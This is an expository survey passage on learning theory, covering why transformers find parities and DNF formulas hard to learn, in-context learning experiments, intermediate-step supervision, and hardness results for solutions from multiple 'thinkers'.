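A function with low sensitivity can still be hard to learn. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not get transformers to generalize well on parities of 5 relevant variables out of 100, although such a parity has a sensitivity of only 5. The network still has to detect which variables matter, and the gradient gives only a weak signal of which ones they are.

A newer theorem concerns individual inputs rather than averages. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) prove that for almost every choice of weights, a transformer has some inputs of sensitivity 0 once the inputs are long enough. A parity has no such inputs, even if it consists of x₁ alone, so a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute x₁ on long enough inputs. Yet in their experiments, transformers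 reliably learned this function at moderate lengths. Results about very long inputs are therefore a poor guide to what a transformer can learn on 20 or 40 variables.

### Noisy parities of half the variables

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared a three-block transformer with a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. The target was a parity of half the input bits, with labels correct between 60% and 100% of the time. Both networks trained on batches of 256 examples, with at least five runs per setting.

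With 8,000 correctly labeled examples and 10,000 training steps, both networks reliably learned a parity of 8 of 16 bits. With ten times as many examples and the same number of steps, the MLP managed 11 of 22 bits, but the transformer did worse than before. Paren also tried increasing the number of steps to 1.25 times the number of examples, so that the transformer saw each example about 320 times. Its accuracy on a parity of 9 of 18 bits was:

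| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: new inputs | Scaled steps: training | Scaled steps: new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized the labels without finding the rule. With 80,000 examples, it could not even fit the training data in 10,000 steps. The more varied data slowed training, but the transformer learned the parity perfectly in 100,000 steps. Gaussian elimination needs only about 28 examples for this task.

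The transformer was better at ignoring wrong labels, which the MLP often memorized. The MLP was better at learning larger parities. These differences may not come from the architecture alone, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and was trained with a different learning rate and different safeguards against memorizing.

A preference for low sensitivity cannot explain why the transformer learned the parity of 8 of 16 bits from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all inputs. That parity has sensitivity 8 on every input, which is also the average for a random function of 16 variables. A function that matches the 8,000 labels and equals 0 on all other inputs would have an average sensitivity below 2.

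### Learning from examples in a prompt

A model doing in-context learning predicts the label of a new input from labeled examples in its prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, trained transformers from scratch to do this. For each training prompt, they drew a new function from a class, used it to label random inputs, and trained the model to predict each label from its input and the preceding examples. The model therefore had to find a method for learning any function in the class.

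The table gives the accuracy on the last label in the prompt. It also shows two simpler methods. The nearest-neighbor method copies the label of the most similar earlier input, and the other method trains a separate feedforward network on the examples in the prompt.

| Class | Variables | Examples | Nearest neighbor | Separate network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% |
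| 3-term DNFs | 28 | 100 | 80.4% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| Parities of 2 variables | 10 | 140 | 81.7% | 100.0% | 53.7% |
| Parities of 3 variables | 20 | 140 | 55.3% | 50.2% | 49.1% |
| Parities of any size | 20 | 140 | 49.2% | 50.6% | 50.6% |

For conjunctions and DNFs, the inputs came from a distribution that made the labels more balanced. Always guessing the more common label would still be right about 70% of the time for conjunctions and 56% for DNFs.

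The transformer failed on parities even though it had enough examples to identify them. Gaussian elimination finds a parity of 20 variables from about 30 random examples. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave the cause of the failure open. One difficulty is that a few examples determine the label of a new input only if their inputs add up to it modulo 2. With 139 earlier examples of 20 variables, the smallest such group usually contains three or four examples, and there are about 15 million possible groups of four. A method that combines the wrong examples predicts no better than chance, so training has few partly successful methods to improve on.

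Transformers did better when given more informative examples in the form of a teaching sequence, which is a list of examples consistent with only one function in the class. For the conjunction x₁ ∧ ¬x₃ over four variables, four examples are enough. The positive examples 1100 and 1001 rule out every literal except x₁ and ¬x₃, and the negative examples 0100 and 1110 show that both are necessary. When prompts began with teaching sequences during both training and testing, transformers predicted all later labels correctly, even for DNFs and sparse parities. They could thus apply a sparse parity once the examples made the hidden set obvious, but had not learned to find the set from random examples.

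Bhattamishra and colleagues also tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B, which had not been trained on this task. Each prompt contained an instruction, examples written as strings of bits, and a new string to label. On conjunctions and majority functions of up to seven variables, all three models did at least as well as the nearest-neighbor method. With 15 variables, GPT-4 still did slightly better than that method. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) later found that when the examples fit both a simpler and a more complex Boolean function, GPT-4's predictions followed the simpler one.

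These language models are now several generations old, and the tests measured how well they could predict a label directly.

### Reasoning at length and running code

A transformer that must give the label immediately has to compute it in one pass through its layers. A model that first writes out its reasoning can use that text as working memory, and a model that can run code can use any standard algorithm. Gaussian elimination, for example, can find a parity consistent with 30 examples on 20 variables in fewer than 13,000 single-bit operations. A model that fails to predict parities in one pass may therefore still be able to learn them by writing out its reasoning or running code.

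In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search for programs instead of predicting labels. The model read labeled examples and proposed short programs that might have produced the labels. A separate procedure ran each program on examples the model had not seen and kept the program with the fewest errors. With 200 labeled examples in total, this method often recovered the exact rule for tasks including parity variants and primality testing. The programs also worked on much longer inputs. Transformers trained by gradient descent, fine-tuned models and in-context prediction often failed to generalize on the same tasks.

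The search avoids the problem of partial progress because it tests complete rules, but it succeeds only if the model proposes the right one. A model can easily propose "the parity of all the bits", but there are about 10^29 ways to choose 50 out of 100 variables, so it would have to calculate an arbitrary set of that size from the examples rather than guess it.

The hardness results for DNF formulas cover every polynomial-time algorithm, including a model that writes out its reasoning or runs code. The same is true of noisy parities if LPN is hard.

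### Breaking a parity into steps

The parity of k variables can be computed as a chain of k − 1 parities of two bits each. Suppose the hidden variables are x₂, x₅, x₇ and x₉, with values 1, 0, 1 and 1:

| Step (mod 2) | Value |
|---|---|
| z₁ = x₂ + x₅ | 1 |
| z₂ = z₁ + x₇ | 0 |
| z₃ = z₂ + x₉ | 1 |

Ordinary examples give only z₃. If they also give z₁ and z₂, the learner can find the hidden variables one or two at a time. It first finds the pair whose parity always equals z₁. Then it finds x₇, the variable that always equals z₁ + z₂, and x₉, the variable that always equals z₂ + z₃.

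For a parity of 50 out of 1,000 variables, there are about 10^85 possible sets of variables. With the partial results, the learner tests 499,500 pairs in the first step and fewer than 1,000 variables in each later step, for a total of fewer than 550,000 candidates. Thirty random examples are very likely to rule out every wrong one.

These tests are correlations between small groups of bits, so they also work as statistical queries. Gradient descent can therefore find each step from averages over examples, but it cannot find a large parity this way from the final labels alone.

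Partial results help even with random noise. If each one is wrong independently 10% of the time, the sum of two neighboring ones still equals the next hidden variable 82% of the time, so a learner can find that variable by counting how often each variable matches the sum. Without the partial results, every known algorithm for large parities with this much noise takes more than polynomial time.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that training a recurrent network on intermediate results can make a task learnable even when it is not learnable from final answers alone. The task must break down into polynomially many simple steps, each depending on only a constant number of earlier results. Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity in a single gradient update if training supplies the correct partial results at every step.

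The steps also have low sensitivity, because each z depends on only two bits, however many variables the whole parity has. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Its solution stayed robust to small changes in the weights even with about 300 input bits, whereas solutions that computed the parity all at once became more fragile within 30 bits.

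### When the steps are still too hard

Intermediate steps help a model only if it can learn each one from the available data. Amani and colleagues used supervised training to teach Llama 3.2 1B a chain of parities from solved examples. The training failed even though the examples showed every step, because each required bit was the parity of three others.

They estimate that, for inputs of L bits, gradient methods need about L² examples to learn a parity of three bits and about L to learn a parity of two. Their method in effect reduced the first problem to the second, because trying both values of the free bit identified one of the three bits in the parity.

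The method also adjusted how much of each solution it revealed based on the model's success on that problem. An earlier method without this adjustment reached only 80% of the maximum reward after more than 16,000 iterations, over 20 times as many as the new method took to learn the whole task.

### What partial results add for DNF formulas

The values of the individual terms are a natural set of partial results for a DNF formula. They show which positive examples satisfy the same term, so the learner can learn each term separately as a conjunction. This makes DNF formulas of polynomial size easy to learn under every distribution.

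The term values make a good formula easy to find by splitting one large search into many small ones. They are not needed to rule out inaccurate formulas, because the counting bound is the same without them.

### Correct steps from several sources

Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that this advantage can disappear when the steps come from more than one source, even if every step is correct. In their model, each source is a "thinker", a fixed rule that writes a solution one bit at a time, using the input and the bits written so far. Different thinkers may take different steps but must reach the same final answer.

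In the hardness results, each new bit is a halfspace function of the preceding bits. If all the solutions come from one thinker, every step is a labeled example of the same halfspace, and linear programming can find weights that fit them all. Learning from the steps is then easy, although learning from final answers alone is hard under cryptographic assumptions.

Their first result involves just two thinkers, and the learner is told which of them wrote each solution. The difficulty is that each thinker covers only some of the inputs. The formula (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) shows how this can hide all the useful information. It can also be written as the CNF formula

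(x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄).

One thinker writes down the value of each term and the other writes down the value of each clause. Suppose they divide the inputs as follows:

| Thinker | Inputs covered | Steps written |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the two terms | Label 0 | 0, 0 |
| Values of the four clauses | Label 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

When the formula is false, all of its terms are false, and when it is true, all of its clauses are true. The label alone therefore determines these steps, so they add no information. If the first thinker covered the positive inputs instead, its steps would show which terms were true.

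Joshi and colleagues use this idea with functions that are hard to learn from labels alone, assuming either that local pseudorandom generators exist or that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. An efficient learner for the mixed solutions would also learn these functions from labels alone, which would contradict the assumption.

The learner can still imitate each thinker separately, so it can write two solutions for a new input. With high probability, one of them matches the solution of the thinker that covers this input, but the learner cannot efficiently tell which one. An easy way to predict which thinker covers a new input would remove this difficulty.

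The second result concerns solutions from several thinkers in random order, without any record of who wrote which. Each thinker now covers all kinds of inputs. Suppose a DNF formula has three terms, at most one of which is ever true, and three thinkers list their values in different orders:

| Thinker | Order of the terms |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 |
| Second | 2, 3, 1 |
| Third | 3, 1, 2 |

If the learner sees the steps 0, 1, 0 for a positive input, the true term could be the second, third or first, depending on the thinker. All three are equally likely, so the learner again gets no information from the steps beyond the label. Learning would be easy if the solutions were sorted by thinker, and even a fairly small set from one thinker would be enough. The proof of this result requires the number of thinkers to grow slowly with the size of the problem, but Joshi and colleagues conjecture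 that two are enough.

Similar mixtures occur in practice. Joshi and colleagues point to MathInstruct, a training set for language models that combines 13 collections of solutions. The style of solution varies with the type of mathematical question, and includes written explanations and computer programs. Another training set, NuminaMath-CoT, contains solutions from many sources rewritten in a uniform format. The hardness results concern worst-case functions and distributions, so they don't show that a typical mixture is hard to learn from, but they give a reason to make solutions consistent as well as correct.

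A learner that can choose which examples come with steps can use several thinkers. Joshi and colleagues give an algorithm that starts with a large set of inputs and their final answers and works in rounds. In each round it requests steps for a small batch of examples, all from one thinker, and finds a rule that fits them. It uses boosting to choose the next batch and to combine the rules at the end. The thinker may change from round to round because boosting needs each rule to be only moderately accurate. To reach a smaller error, the algorithm needs more final answers and a few more rounds, but each batch stays the same size.
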